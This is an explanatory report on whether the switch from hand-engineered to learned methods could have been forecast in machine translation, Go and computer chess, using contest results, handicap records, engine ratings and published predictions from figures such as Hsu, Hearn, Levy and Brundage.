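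The contest's official measure was human judgement, not BLEU. Judges from the competing research groups ranked up to five anonymous translations of a sentence from best to worst. *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) combined 542,732 pairwise comparisons from these rankings into a score for each system. From English to German, Edinburgh's syntax-based system scored 0.359 and Montreal's network 0.334, too close to rank one above the other. The organisers warn that automatic scores can't fairly compare systems of different kinds. PROMT, a commercial program built on hand-written rules, tied for third place in the human ranking despite a much lower BLEU score than the systems ranked near it.

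In the judges' ranking, neural translation from English to German drew level in September 2015 but did not win. It won clearly that December at IWSLT, a contest on translating talks. *Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Cho and Manning, 2016) reports that the leading English-to-German system scored 30.85 BLEU and the runner-up 26.18. When people corrected the translations, the neural system's needed corrections amounting to 16.16% of the words, about a quarter fewer than the runner-up's 21.84%. Luong and Manning had built the winning system, but the contest was public.

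In English-to-German translation, the crossover therefore came in late 2015 for talks and in 2016 for news. An observer at the end of 2014 could not have calculated either date, but could reasonably have guessed that a public win would come within a year or two. A method that had barely existed two years earlier had already matched the best scores in two translation directions on the researchers' own tests. That guess would have been right for German, about a year ahead of the IWSLT result. In telephone speech the public had less than five months' notice, and in image classification it had about three months'.

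By the autumn of 2015 there was another reason to expect neural systems to improve. Jean and colleagues pointed out that most of them learned only from translated sentence pairs and ignored the much larger supply of text in a single language, which phrase-based systems had always used to judge whether a sentence looked natural. The Edinburgh team found a simple remedy, called back-translation. They had a machine translate real German text into English, then trained the English-to-German network on the resulting pairs. Even if the machine's English was poor, the network was still learning to write genuine German. Sennrich's July talk shows how much each change helped on the 2015 WMT texts.

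| English-to-German system | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Syntax-based | 24.4 |
| Neural, basic version | 22.0 |
| Neural, with rare words split into pieces | 22.8 |
| Neural, also with back-translation | 25.7 |
| Neural, also averaging four networks | 26.5 |

Back-translation contributed 2.9 of the 4.5 points and put the network ahead of the older system. Sennrich's later timeline dates both back-translation and word splitting to 2015. Someone following this research could therefore have expected a neural win at WMT in 2016 some months before the judges confirmed it. The earlier scores, however, did not indicate that one training technique would be worth more than two years of ordinary progress.

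### The 2016 contest and Google's switch

*Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that judges ranked the neural system first or tied for first in seven of eight translation directions, among systems restricted to the organisers' data. Among all entrants, it ranked first outright in both directions for German and Czech and tied for first in both for Romanian. From English to German it scored 34.2 BLEU, against 30.6 for Edinburgh's syntax-based system.

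From English to Russian, however, the judges preferred PROMT's rule-based program to Edinburgh's neural network, even though the program had the lower BLEU score, 22.3 against 26.0. From Romanian to English, they preferred Edinburgh's neural system to its phrase-based one, even though the phrase-based system had the higher BLEU score, 35.2 against 33.9. A forecaster who relied on BLEU would have dated the crossover too early for Russian and too late for Romanian.

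The switch also took longer for some languages than for others. In 2016, a phrase-based system from Edinburgh still tied for first place with three others in Finnish-to-English translation. It is fair to say that machine translation switched in 2016 for German and Czech, but a forecast about machine translation would have needed to specify which languages it covered.

Sennrich ended his July talk by predicting that the neural method would extend its lead over phrase-based systems and that industry would adopt it, but he gave no date. On 27 September 2016, Google announced that its translation service had begun using a neural system for Chinese to English. Google's researchers reported that the new system reduced translation errors by an average of 60% compared with the phrase-based product, across several language pairs. This means that, in ratings by bilingual people, the new system closed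 an average of 60% of the gap between the old system and human translators. The figure probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the sentences were isolated and fairly simple and Google was testing its own product, but the direction agrees with what the WMT judges had found.

As with photo search, a large company adopted the method within months of its clear public win. Google's researchers had been working on neural translation since at least 2014, and the company had more text and computing power than any university entrant. An outsider who followed only the contests would have had a year's notice of the product if the September 2015 tie had convinced them.

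### From translation systems to general language models

Translation has since gone through another change of method, from dedicated neural translators to general language models such as GPT and Gemini, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can translate although they weren't designed only for that. Both kinds of system are learned, so this change is not a crossover in the sense used here. It still tests whether yearly results give useful warning of a change in a field that has already been through one.

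The shift to large language models (LLMs) shows in the titles of the organisers' yearly reports, which were "LLMs are here but not quite there yet" in 2023 and "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet" in 2024. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) name Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best system overall and the winner in 14 language pairs. Most of the 36 submissions used language models, usually after further training for translation. The human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs, and in the other nine the judges ranked at least one system above them.

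In 2025, automatic scores alone would again have misled a forecaster into concluding that specialised translation systems were still ahead. One such system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems.

An Edinburgh-style chart would also have been harder to draw for this switch. In 2025 the organisers deliberately chose more difficult texts, gave systems whole documents instead of single sentences, and introduced seven new language pairs among the 16 listed for the main contest. Scoring every system on an old test no longer solves the problem, because a language model may have been trained on the old texts and their translations. Kocmi and colleagues collected recent material partly to avoid this. Old tests can also become too easy. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on the company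 Cohere's translation model, describes the widely used test WMT24++ as mostly "solved" by the top systems and significantly easier than the 2026 contest.

The evidence from 2026 agrees with the evidence from 2025, but it is weaker where it comes from machine judges. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the contest's systems in 21 language pairs. Large general-purpose models such as GPT 5.5 were consistently near the top, and small open models were near the bottom. Several of the small models are also general-purpose, so the ranking separates large models from small ones more clearly than general models from specialised ones. University teams were also building on language models. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate candidate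 translations, then used language models to compare them in pairs and vote for the best.

The yearly results did give more warning this time. At the end of 2023, two years before Gemini won nearly everywhere, the organisers had already judged that language models were close to overtaking the existing systems. A reader who agreed, and who thought the models were improving quickly, could reasonably have forecast a switch within one to three years, a range narrow enough to count as a prediction. But the texts changed every year and the automatic scores disagreed with the judges, so the reader had no reliable measure of how fast the gap was closing and no way to use one to choose between 2024, 2025 and 2026.

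## Go, 2007 to 2016

Between 2007 and 2015, at least five people predicted when a Go program would beat the best human players, and some explained how they had worked out the date. They did not predict when learned methods would overtake hand-engineered ones, but AlphaGo reached the two milestones within months of each other. In speech recognition, image classification and translation, hardly anyone published a date for the switch to learned methods before it happened.

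In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A weaker player takes Black and starts with several *handicap stones* on the board. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. The difference in rank sets the handicap, so a player three ranks below another takes three stones. Professionals have their own dan ranks, from 1 to 9, which are much closer together in strength.

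computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts all these on one scale by treating three professional ranks as one stone and a professional 9-dan as an amateur 9-dan. It counts a handicap of $n$ stones as $n - \tfrac{1}{2}$, since White moves next. A program that needs four stones to beat a top professional is therefore rated at about $9 - 3.5 = 5.5$ amateur dan.

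### Judging positions by random play

Chess programs search many moves ahead and then score the final positions, largely by adding up the pieces. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, explain why this worked badly in Go. A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess. There is also no quick way to tell who is ahead, because the value of a stone depends on all the others.

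From about 2006 the best programs used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which judges a position by playing it out at random many times. The program builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps:

1. Follow promising moves from the current position to a position at the edge of the tree.
2. Play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Add the win or loss to the totals for every position along the path.
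4. Add a new position to the tree.

In the first step the program has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. A standard rule, from a paper that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in September 2006, picks the move with the highest value of

$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the program has tried the move, $w$ is how many of those games it won, $N$ is the number of tries across all moves, and $c$ controls how much the program explores. Suppose $c$ is 1, one move has won 60 games out of 100, and the only other move has won 5 out of 10. Their values are 0.82 and 1.19, so the program tries the second move next, even though it has won a smaller share of its games. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, 65,000 wins in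 100,000 games are safer evidence than 7 in 10.

Monte Carlo tree search was the incumbent method in Go. People had designed the search, and a basic version used only the rules of the game. Stronger versions added some Go knowledge, such as a collection of patterns for 3-by-3 areas of the board. According to computer-go.info, extra processing power had done little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Monte Carlo tree search let them benefit from bigger computers, because a program can easily divide its random games among many processors.

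### Handicaps from 1991 to 2016

The longest early record comes from the Ing Foundation in Taiwan, which ran a yearly tournament for programs from 1985 to 2000. The winner could then play three young trainee professionals, typically about amateur 6-dan, for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The prize for winning an even match was 40 million Taiwanese dollars, or about 1.3 million US dollars at the 2000 exchange rate. The match list on computer-go.info shows programs winning with handicaps of 17 stones in 1991, 15 and 13 in 1995, and 11 in 1997, but never 9. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimates that programs improved by a bit under a stone a year, but describes the progress as jumpy.

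These results probably overstate how strong the programs were. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, gave the program HandTalk 20 stones and won, although two much stronger players had lost to it in 1995 when they gave it 13 stones. Gailly had spent many games learning its weaknesses, and he may have played a weaker commercial version.

After the switch to Monte Carlo tree search, programs also had ratings from regular play against people on KGS, an internet Go server. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (Ball 2012) lists Zen, a leading program, at 1-dan in 2009, 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012. Grace, whose data extend into 2013, estimates that Zen improved by close to one dan a year.

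The table gives some of the wins by programs over professionals of the top two ranks, from the same match list.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim (8-dan) | 9 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Chun-Hsun Chou (9-dan) | 7 |
| December 2011 | Zen | Meiko Tei (9-dan) | 6 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya (9-dan) | 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida (9-dan) | 4 |
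| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda (9-dan) | 4 |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho (9-dan) | 4 |
| March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi (9-dan) | 3 |

Single games are noisy evidence, and MoGo's win over Chou was its only win in four games. Still, the handicap fell by three stones, to four, in the three years to March 2012, and then stayed there for another three years. Crazy Stone lost to Cho with a three-stone handicap in 2015. Schaeffer and colleagues had noticed the change by July 2014, writing that progress had been "slower" over the past few years. Brundage also mentions that the highest rank programs achieved on KGS rose more slowly. Zen won at three stones after its author had reportedly added neural networks.

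Part of the slowdown may come from measuring strength in stones. Fairbairn argues in a forum post, *Man vs Machine article in wired*, that amateurs underestimate how much four stones mean near the top, because at their own level they can gain that much with a bit of hard study.

### Hsu's case for brute force

In 1997, just after Deep Blue's victory at chess, a New York Times article suggested that Go might take computers a hundred years or more, according to *Notch one more for computers*. Ten years later Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's main designers, thought that a chess-style search on a fast enough machine could beat the best Go players within about a decade.

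Newswise's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* summarises Hsu's reasoning. A Go player has about six times as many moves to consider as a chess player, so after nine moves the number of possibilities is about 10 million times as large. Hsu expected that within ten years he could build a special-purpose machine a million times as powerful as Deep Blue. He also proposed ways to skip moves that could not matter and to reuse conclusions from one part of the search in another.

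The arithmetic works in the best case, where skipping irrelevant moves reduces the number of positions to roughly its square root. The gap after nine moves then falls from 10 million to about 3,200, and a millionfold increase in computing power would be enough for a search of about 15 moves. The millionfold increase is harder to justify. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows only a thousandfold between 1997 and 2017, so the other factor of a thousand would have to come from a larger or more specialised machine. A deeper search would also not have solved the problem of judging the final positions.

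Hsu forecast the date well but was wrong about the method. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), an article by Alan Levinovitz in Wired, reports that Hsu thought Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans, but AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search.

### Hearn's 32 years and the stone-a-year trend

In February 2009 Robert Hearn of Dartmouth College asked a mailing list of Go programmers when a computer would beat a professional, because he wanted figures for a talk. His post, *How long until a computer beats a pro*, included a rough calculation he had made the previous August, just after MoGo beat Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap.

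One of MoGo's programmers had said that doubling the computing let the program win 63% of games against its unimproved version. That is a difference of about 92 Elo points, which Hearn took to be worth half a stone. Kim thought that a game at eight stones would be hard. If computing doubles every two years, the wait until a similar supercomputer plays as well as Kim is

$$8\ \text{stones} \times 2\ \frac{\text{doublings}}{\text{stone}} \times 2\ \frac{\text{years}}{\text{doubling}} = 32\ \text{years},$$

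which puts the date at 2040. Extending progress of one stone a year from the same starting point gives eight years, or 2016. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March of that year.

The two forecasts differ because Hearn's includes only the gains from faster hardware, a quarter of a stone a year. The historical rate was one stone a year, so the other three-quarters had to come from better programs or from programmers using more machines. Hearn knew he had left out better programs, but guessed that they would shorten the wait by only about a decade, to 22 years. That implies that better software adds about a ninth of a stone a year, far less than the past record suggested. He also warned that the wait could be longer than he forecast, since a program's gains against a weaker version of itself may not carry over to other opponents.

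Grace's estimates fall between these. She found that doubling a Go program's computing power added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains from each further doubling, and that hardware might account for about half of all progress. At half a stone a year, hardware alone would have closed Kim's eight-stone gap in 16 years, by 2024.

However, an observer in 2008 might have estimated a rate slower than one stone a year. HandTalk had won with a handicap of 11 stones against trainees in 1997, and MoGo won with nine against a much stronger professional in 2008. On computer-go.info's scale, this is an improvement of 4.7 stones in 10.7 years, or 0.44 a year, and at that rate another eight stones would take until 2027. HandTalk's opponents had little experience of playing it, so the true rate was probably faster, but there was no good way to tell how much faster.

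### A bet on a 2-dan amateur

The stone-a-year trend could also be too optimistic, as a bet from 1997 shows. John Tromp, an amateur whom computer-go.info lists as 2-dan, bet Darren Cook $1,000 that no computer would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (Leitl, 2012) reproduces Ball's account of what followed. At the end of 2010 Tromp beat the program Many Faces of Go four games to none. In January 2012 he lost a rematch against Zen three games to one.

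Tromp's bet would have been risky if it had run a year longer. He may also have been lucky not to face Zen, which had already reached 3-dan on KGS in 2010. But the stone-a-year trend was less accurate than his bet. Extrapolating it from HandTalk's apparent strength in late 1997 gives a 2-dan program in 2004, about five years before Zen reached that level.

### Forecasts during the slowdown

Hiroshi Yamashita, the author of the Go program Aya (Chessprogramming wiki, *Hiroshi Yamashita*), made his four-year forecast in 2011, before the slowdown. Zen's ranks on KGS support a similar date. Zen had gained 1.5 dan a year since 2009 and needed about five more dan to match a 9-dan professional. It would have reached that level in 2014 at its recent rate, or in 2016 at one dan a year. Brundage, who reports Yamashita's forecast, thinks Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated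 the exercise in early 2015, because of the slowdown.

The professional matches give a rough estimate of how much later. The table shows when the handicap would reach zero on a straight line drawn from MoGo's win at seven stones in February 2009 through a later result.

| Later result | Stones gained per year | Even game |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 1.0 | 2016 |
| March 2014 | 0.6 | 2021 |
| March 2015 | 0.5 | 2023 |

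The extrapolation became less accurate as the event approached. A line through only the results from March 2012 to March 2015 is flat, so it gives no date.

In 2014 Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. He gave no calculation, but his answer was reasonable given the recent matches. Levinovitz thought that even ten years might be too optimistic. At a conference in 2015 Brundage asked a similar question of Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved one form of poker, and Bowling said five years at most.

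| Forecaster | Made | Basis | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | Chess-style search on faster machines | About 2017 |
| Hearn | February 2009, from a 2008 estimate | Faster hardware alone | 2040 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Trend in program strength | 2015 |
| Coulom | 2014 | Judgement | About 2024 |
| Bowling | 2015 | Judgement | By 2020 |

If the target is AlphaGo's victory over Lee in March 2016, Hsu and Yamashita were each off by about a year, Coulom by eight and Hearn by 24, while Bowling's limit held. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Three games do not prove that AlphaGo was the stronger player, but in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version Ke had faced, so the new one was probably stronger than any human even if the older one was not. Choosing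 2017 would make Hsu's date exact and Yamashita's two years early.

DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo said that experts had expected a win over an elite professional to take at least another ten years. Brundage objects that nobody had polled experts rigorously and that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic. The spread of dates in the table supports him. Coulom knew the subject as well as anyone, but his forecast was one person's hesitant answer to a journalist.

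### One year of neural networks

None of these five forecasts relied on neural networks, as far as the published accounts show. Neural networks had long been used in Go, but the results were not promising. NeuroGo, from 1996, combined several specialised networks, such as one for the opening. TD-Gammon's success at backgammon had not been repeated in Go. When a blogger posted extracts from Levinovitz's article in May 2014, a reader asked whether anyone had tried deep networks with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The reader was curious how such a program would play but did not expect it to match the best programs.

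The first strong result came that December from Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, who trained an eight-layer convolutional network on professional games to predict the next move. The network beat the traditional program GNU Go in 86% of games without looking ahead, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Maddison and colleagues, who included later members of the AlphaGo team, published a similar network the same month.

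An 86% score is a lead of about 315 Elo points, but the opponent was much weaker than Zen or Crazy Stone, so the score can't be used to calculate the gap to those programs or how fast it was closing. The result did make the direction much clearer. MIT Technology Review's headline that month said that neural networks "Look Set to Thrash the Best Human Go Players", but gave no date. Someone who remembered how quickly networks had improved at image classification might reasonably have guessed one to three years.

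In 2015, Facebook's program darkfmcts3, which combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, reached a solid 5-dan on KGS, two or three dan higher than a few months earlier. Zen had held that rank in 2012 and had improved little since. Anyone extrapolating from these figures would have expected the networks to take the lead within months.

Learned methods had already overtaken hand-engineered ones in Go, but only inside DeepMind. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) describes the company's program of the same name. DeepMind first trained a *policy network* on 30 million moves by human experts until it predicted their next move 57% of the time, compared with a previous record of 44%. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself. DeepMind used more self-play to train a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo still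 ran a Monte Carlo tree search, but the policy network narrowed this to likely moves and the value network evaluated positions the search reached.

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against the leading Go programs. It also beat them after giving them four free moves at the start. DeepMind then invited Fan Hui, a professional 2-dan and European champion, to a private match in October 2015, which AlphaGo won 5–0. Fan won two of five less formal games with less time per move.

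The crossover therefore took place by October 2015, but the public did not learn of it until 27 January 2016. Outsiders had warning from the networks of December 2014, about ten months before the crossover and about thirteen months before the announcement. As in translation, a good guess would have relied on the rapid progress of a new method rather than on two trend lines.

### How much of the jump was hardware?

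Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the victory over Fan a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage thought the jump looked smaller after adjusting for the resources DeepMind had used. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Zen and Crazy Stone each had one or two developers. It also had a large set of human games from KGS, though Brundage had not checked what data the other programs used.

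The difference in hardware was greater still. The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and its rating of around 2,200 was only slightly above those of Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, and was rated well over 3,000. The version that played Fan used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, according to computer-go.info. Brundage found no rival with more than about 36 ordinary processors, although the largest version of Facebook's program used 64 graphics processors.

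Grace's figure of about 100 Elo points per doubling allows a rough check on his adjustment. Going from 36 to 1,920 processors is 5.7 doublings, so the same increase might have given an older program up to 570 points. The largest AlphaGo was more than 800 points ahead of older programs. So hardware could explain much of the lead but probably not all of it, particularly since the gains shrink with each doubling. AlphaGo also beat existing programs with its own search switched off.

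The adjustment does little to help forecast a date, because a forecaster would have had to predict that a large company would spend so much on Go. Brundage recalls that game-AI experts had agreed at a gathering about a year earlier that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress, but a graph of past Go programs could not have shown when such an effort would begin.

Hardware did help Brundage forecast the match against Lee, one day before it began. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's ratings on different amounts of hardware at two seconds per move. He extrapolated the trend to about five minutes per move, roughly seven doublings, and the projected rating reached Lee's level of around 3,500. Reaching that level required at most about 70 points per doubling, well within what Go programs had gained before. Brundage gave AlphaGo "a very good chance", partly because DeepMind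 was still improving the program and seemed confident, and AlphaGo won 4–1.

### The argument over the trend

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about whether AlphaGo broke the trend, as part of an argument about whether AI progress tends to come in sudden jumps. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo contained little new technology and "yet it broke trends on Go performance". Christiano replied with a calculation a few days later, in a conversation recorded by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky.

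He said that programs had gained about a stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and had reached 4 or 5 amateur dan in 2012. The AlphaGo that beat Fan about four years later was 4 or 5 stones stronger, and one of those stones came from more computing during play. On this measure, AlphaGo was close to the old trend.

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the unit for measuring progress in hindsight, because they made the jump look predictable. He asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps, and said that going from amateur 5-dan to professional 9-dan in four years was a huge leap. Christiano answered that by "stone" he meant a fixed difference in Elo, and that the graph of past progress predated AlphaGo.

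AlphaGo's results support Christiano on the size of the lead. Winning 499 games out of 500 implies a lead of about 1,080 Elo points, or 4.7 stones at DeepMind's conversion of 230 points per stone. One more loss would lower this to about 4.2 stones. AlphaGo also beat the other programs after giving them four free moves, a direct test that doesn't depend on any conversion.

But his trend line assumes that progress continued at a stone a year, and the hand-designed programs had fallen behind that rate. Zen's win over Takemiya in March 2012 puts it at about 5.5 dan. If programs had improved by a stone a year from there, they would have reached the level of a 9-dan professional in September 2015, six months before Lee's defeat. The hand-designed programs still needed a four-stone handicap in 2015, so AlphaGo made up several years of missing progress at once. It was a sudden jump compared with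 existing programs, as Diamond said, and it returned the best program roughly to where the long-run trend would have put it, as Christiano said.

Christiano conceded that AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned only by playing itself, broke from the trend by much more. DeepMind rated it about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. At an earlier rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for extra computing during play and some more because self-play exaggerates differences in rating. That left seven to nine years, but his final best guess was about ten.

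Stones are a poor unit for measuring strength at that level. At 230 points per stone, 3,200 points is almost 14 stones, which would make AlphaGo Zero nine or ten stones stronger than a top professional. Fairbairn mentions a popular saying that a top professional would need only four stones to beat a perfect player. The saying may be wrong, but it is a good reason to doubt that AlphaGo Zero could have given a top professional nine stones and won. Most of this lead came after the crossover, so it has little bearing on whether anyone could have forecast the date.

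## Chess engines, 2017 to 2024

Improvement in Go programs had slowed before neural networks overtook them, but hand-written chess engines kept improving until learned engines overtook them. People used ratings to predict when a chess program would beat the world champion, and some came close. But forecasts of when a learned engine would overtake the hand-written ones seem to have begun only after one had already done so in private.

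A traditional chess engine has two main parts. The *search* looks many moves ahead, using a method called alpha-beta that skips lines of play it can prove won't affect the choice of move. The *evaluation* scores the positions the search reaches. In a hand-written evaluation, programmers decide which features of a position count, such as the pieces each side has, the safety of the kings and the arrangement of the pawns.

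### Forecasting the defeat of the world champion

Grace reports that the best program on a long-running Swedish rating list gained about 50 Elo points a year from 1985 to 2007, and cites an estimate of 40 points a year from 1960 to the early 1990s. Faster computers explain part of this. By one estimate, a program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper, and each extra level added about 200 points for programs rated below 2,000. If speed doubles every two years, a sixfold increase takes 5.2 years, which gives 39 points a year. But deeper search helped stronger programs less, and Grace thinks hardware accounted for about half of all progress.

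David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, is the best-known forecaster of this trend. In 1968 he bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* (February 2016), he wrote that he had also predicted 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning world champion. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he had said that he got this date by plotting programs' performances against humans by year and fitting a straight line.

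Levy (1986), in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, made the forecast eleven years before Deep Blue's victory, but the exact year he projected is doubtful. Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, a post to an internet chess group, gives the year as 1994, citing a 1991 book that Levy co-wrote. Whitley's account is second-hand, but he wrote it before the outcome was known. Both dates could be right if the trend line reached the champion's rating in 1994 and Levy expected a match victory later. Even 1994 would be a good forecast, since it was only three years early.

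Levy's trend line was more accurate than his judgement. At the 1989 computer championship, organisers asked 43 experts and strong players when a program would be able to defeat the world champion. Whitley reports an average answer of 2005, excluding those who said never. Levy said 2014. He recalled in 2006 that even in 1997 he did not expect Deep Blue to have improved enough in the 15 months since its previous match with Kasparov to win the rematch. He had no such trend line for Go, and his guess of about 2035 was 19 years too late.

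Robert Hyatt, who wrote the former champion program Cray Blitz, predicted 2000 in the survey but had moved his forecast to 2010–2020 by 1993. His program could not determine whether a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop, was a strength or a weakness when no friendly pawn defended it. He was right that evaluation was a weakness, but deeper search compensated for it enough to beat Kasparov. Learned engines addressed the weakness directly about 20 years later.

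### Stockfish's steady gains

By 2017 the leading engine was Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers. Its evaluation was still hand-written. The developers test proposed changes with a system called Fishtest, which runs thousands of games between the new version and the current one on volunteers' computers. At its busiest in 2019, Fishtest used 17,466 processor cores and played 25,600 games a minute, according to Stockfish's announcement of version 11.

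Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions on the same model of processor, so the gains come from better software alone. The columns show each side's time for a whole game, excluding a small bonus for each move.

| Version | Released | 8 seconds | 1 minute | 2 min 24 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | 3,032 | 3,279 | 3,309 |
| 9 | February 2018 | 3,083 | 3,289 | 3,397 |
| 10 | November 2018 | 3,129 | 3,322 | 3,393 |
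| 11 | January 2020 | 3,158 | 3,383 | 3,440 |
| 12 (with a neural network) | September 2020 | 3,326 | 3,488 | 3,530 |

From version 8 to version 11, Stockfish gained between 32 and 41 rating points a year. If half of the earlier trend of 50 points a year came from hardware, better software had contributed about 25 points a year. Ratings from different lists are only roughly comparable, but there is no sign that improvements to hand-written evaluation were running out.

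### AlphaZero's disputed victory

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. It judged positions with a neural network and used Monte Carlo tree search instead of alpha-beta. Lystad's *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero* reports that AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish 8, drew 72 and lost none. That score is 64% of the points, equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo.

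Critics objected to the match conditions. Stockfish 8 was 13 months old, and version 9 came out two months later. In the table above, version 9 is between 10 and 88 points stronger, so Stockfish's age could explain between a tenth and most of AlphaZero's lead. Each side also had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not spend longer on difficult positions, and AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised processors. A year later DeepMind published a match of 1,000 games that resolved the objection to the time limit, but not the one to the hardware. Under normal tournament time limits, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, which implies a lead of about 50 points.

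DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody could enter it in a tournament or add it to a public rating list. Its victory over Stockfish made it likely that a public engine of the same kind would eventually beat Stockfish too, but it did not show how fast such engines were improving, so nobody could calculate the date from it.

### A hindcast from Leela's ratings

In early 2018, volunteers began building Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They donated computer time so that it could play itself, and published new ratings as it learned.

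When Leela was 25 days old, a chess.com user called drmrboss estimated in *Leela Zero (Stockfish without human knowledge), like Alpha 0* that it was gaining 50 rating points a day. Its rating from games against earlier versions of itself was 4,000, but that was equivalent to only about 1,500 on a public list of engines. He projected that it would reach 2,750 by day 50, which was nearly right. Silver (2018), in *Leela Chess Zero*, put it at 2,700 on good hardware on 26 April, about two months into the project. The interview in the same piece gives a range of 2,600 to 2,800, with Stockfish at about 3,300.

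If Leela had kept gaining 50 points a day, it would have drawn level with Stockfish on day 61, around the end of April. The April figure gave an average gain of 34 points a day since day 25, a rate that would have closed the remaining 600 points by mid-May. People argued in *TCEC Season 12 with Stockfish Zero aka Leela Chess Zero* about whether progress was already flattening, and Dann Corbit compared the curve to a square root. Fitting a square root to the same two ratings delays the crossing by only about six days.

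Progress then stalled for three months, according to drmrboss's post *Leela Zero( A Neural Network engine similar to Alpha Zero)*, which probably dates from about August 2018. After the stall, a newly trained network was only 25 points stronger than the previous best. drmrboss rated the new network at about 3,200 on one graphics card and 3,300 on a faster one.

Leela's gain of 25 points in three months is equivalent to 100 a year. Stockfish was gaining about 40 a year, so the gap was closing by about 60. Stockfish's progress had hardly mattered when Leela was gaining 34 points a day, but now it offset two-fifths of Leela's gains. If Stockfish was still rated 3,300, Leela was 100 points behind on the slower card and would catch up in 1.7 years, in spring 2020. On the faster card, Leela would already have been level, which seems unlikely because an earlier post in the thread gives a match score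 of 18–4 in Stockfish's favour. The two sets of ratings probably came from different scales.

Leela won season 15 of TCEC, the leading tournament for chess engines, in spring 2019. The April hindcast was about a year too early, and the August one, with the slower card, was about a year too late. The ratings had tracked a single network, which improves more slowly as it approaches the best it can do. Later gains depended on starting again with better networks and training methods, and no one could have predicted from the old network's curve when those would arrive.

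### Who published a date?

In 2018, projections circulated among Leela's followers that it would pass Stockfish 9 around November of that year, about six months earlier than its actual tournament win. These projections were closer than either hindcast. A sceptic in the forum thread *LCZero Elo*, however, thought that Leela might reach 2,000 within twelve months, "but 3400, definitely not".

On 9 July 2018, Metaculus opened a question on when a self-learning engine, such as Leela, would become computer chess champion. It drew 91 forecasters and resolved on 6 June 2019. Outsiders were therefore trying to forecast the date nearly a year before the event. AlphaZero had alerted them to the possibility, and hardly anyone would have had reason to ask the question a year earlier.

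### How the choice of computer moves the date

Leela's win left open which method was better. In October 2019 Stockfish regained the TCEC title by beating an engine derived from Leela. Chance alone could produce such reversals between two nearly equal engines. In a 100-game match with three-quarters of the games drawn, the standard deviation of the score is 2.5 points, equivalent to about 17 Elo.

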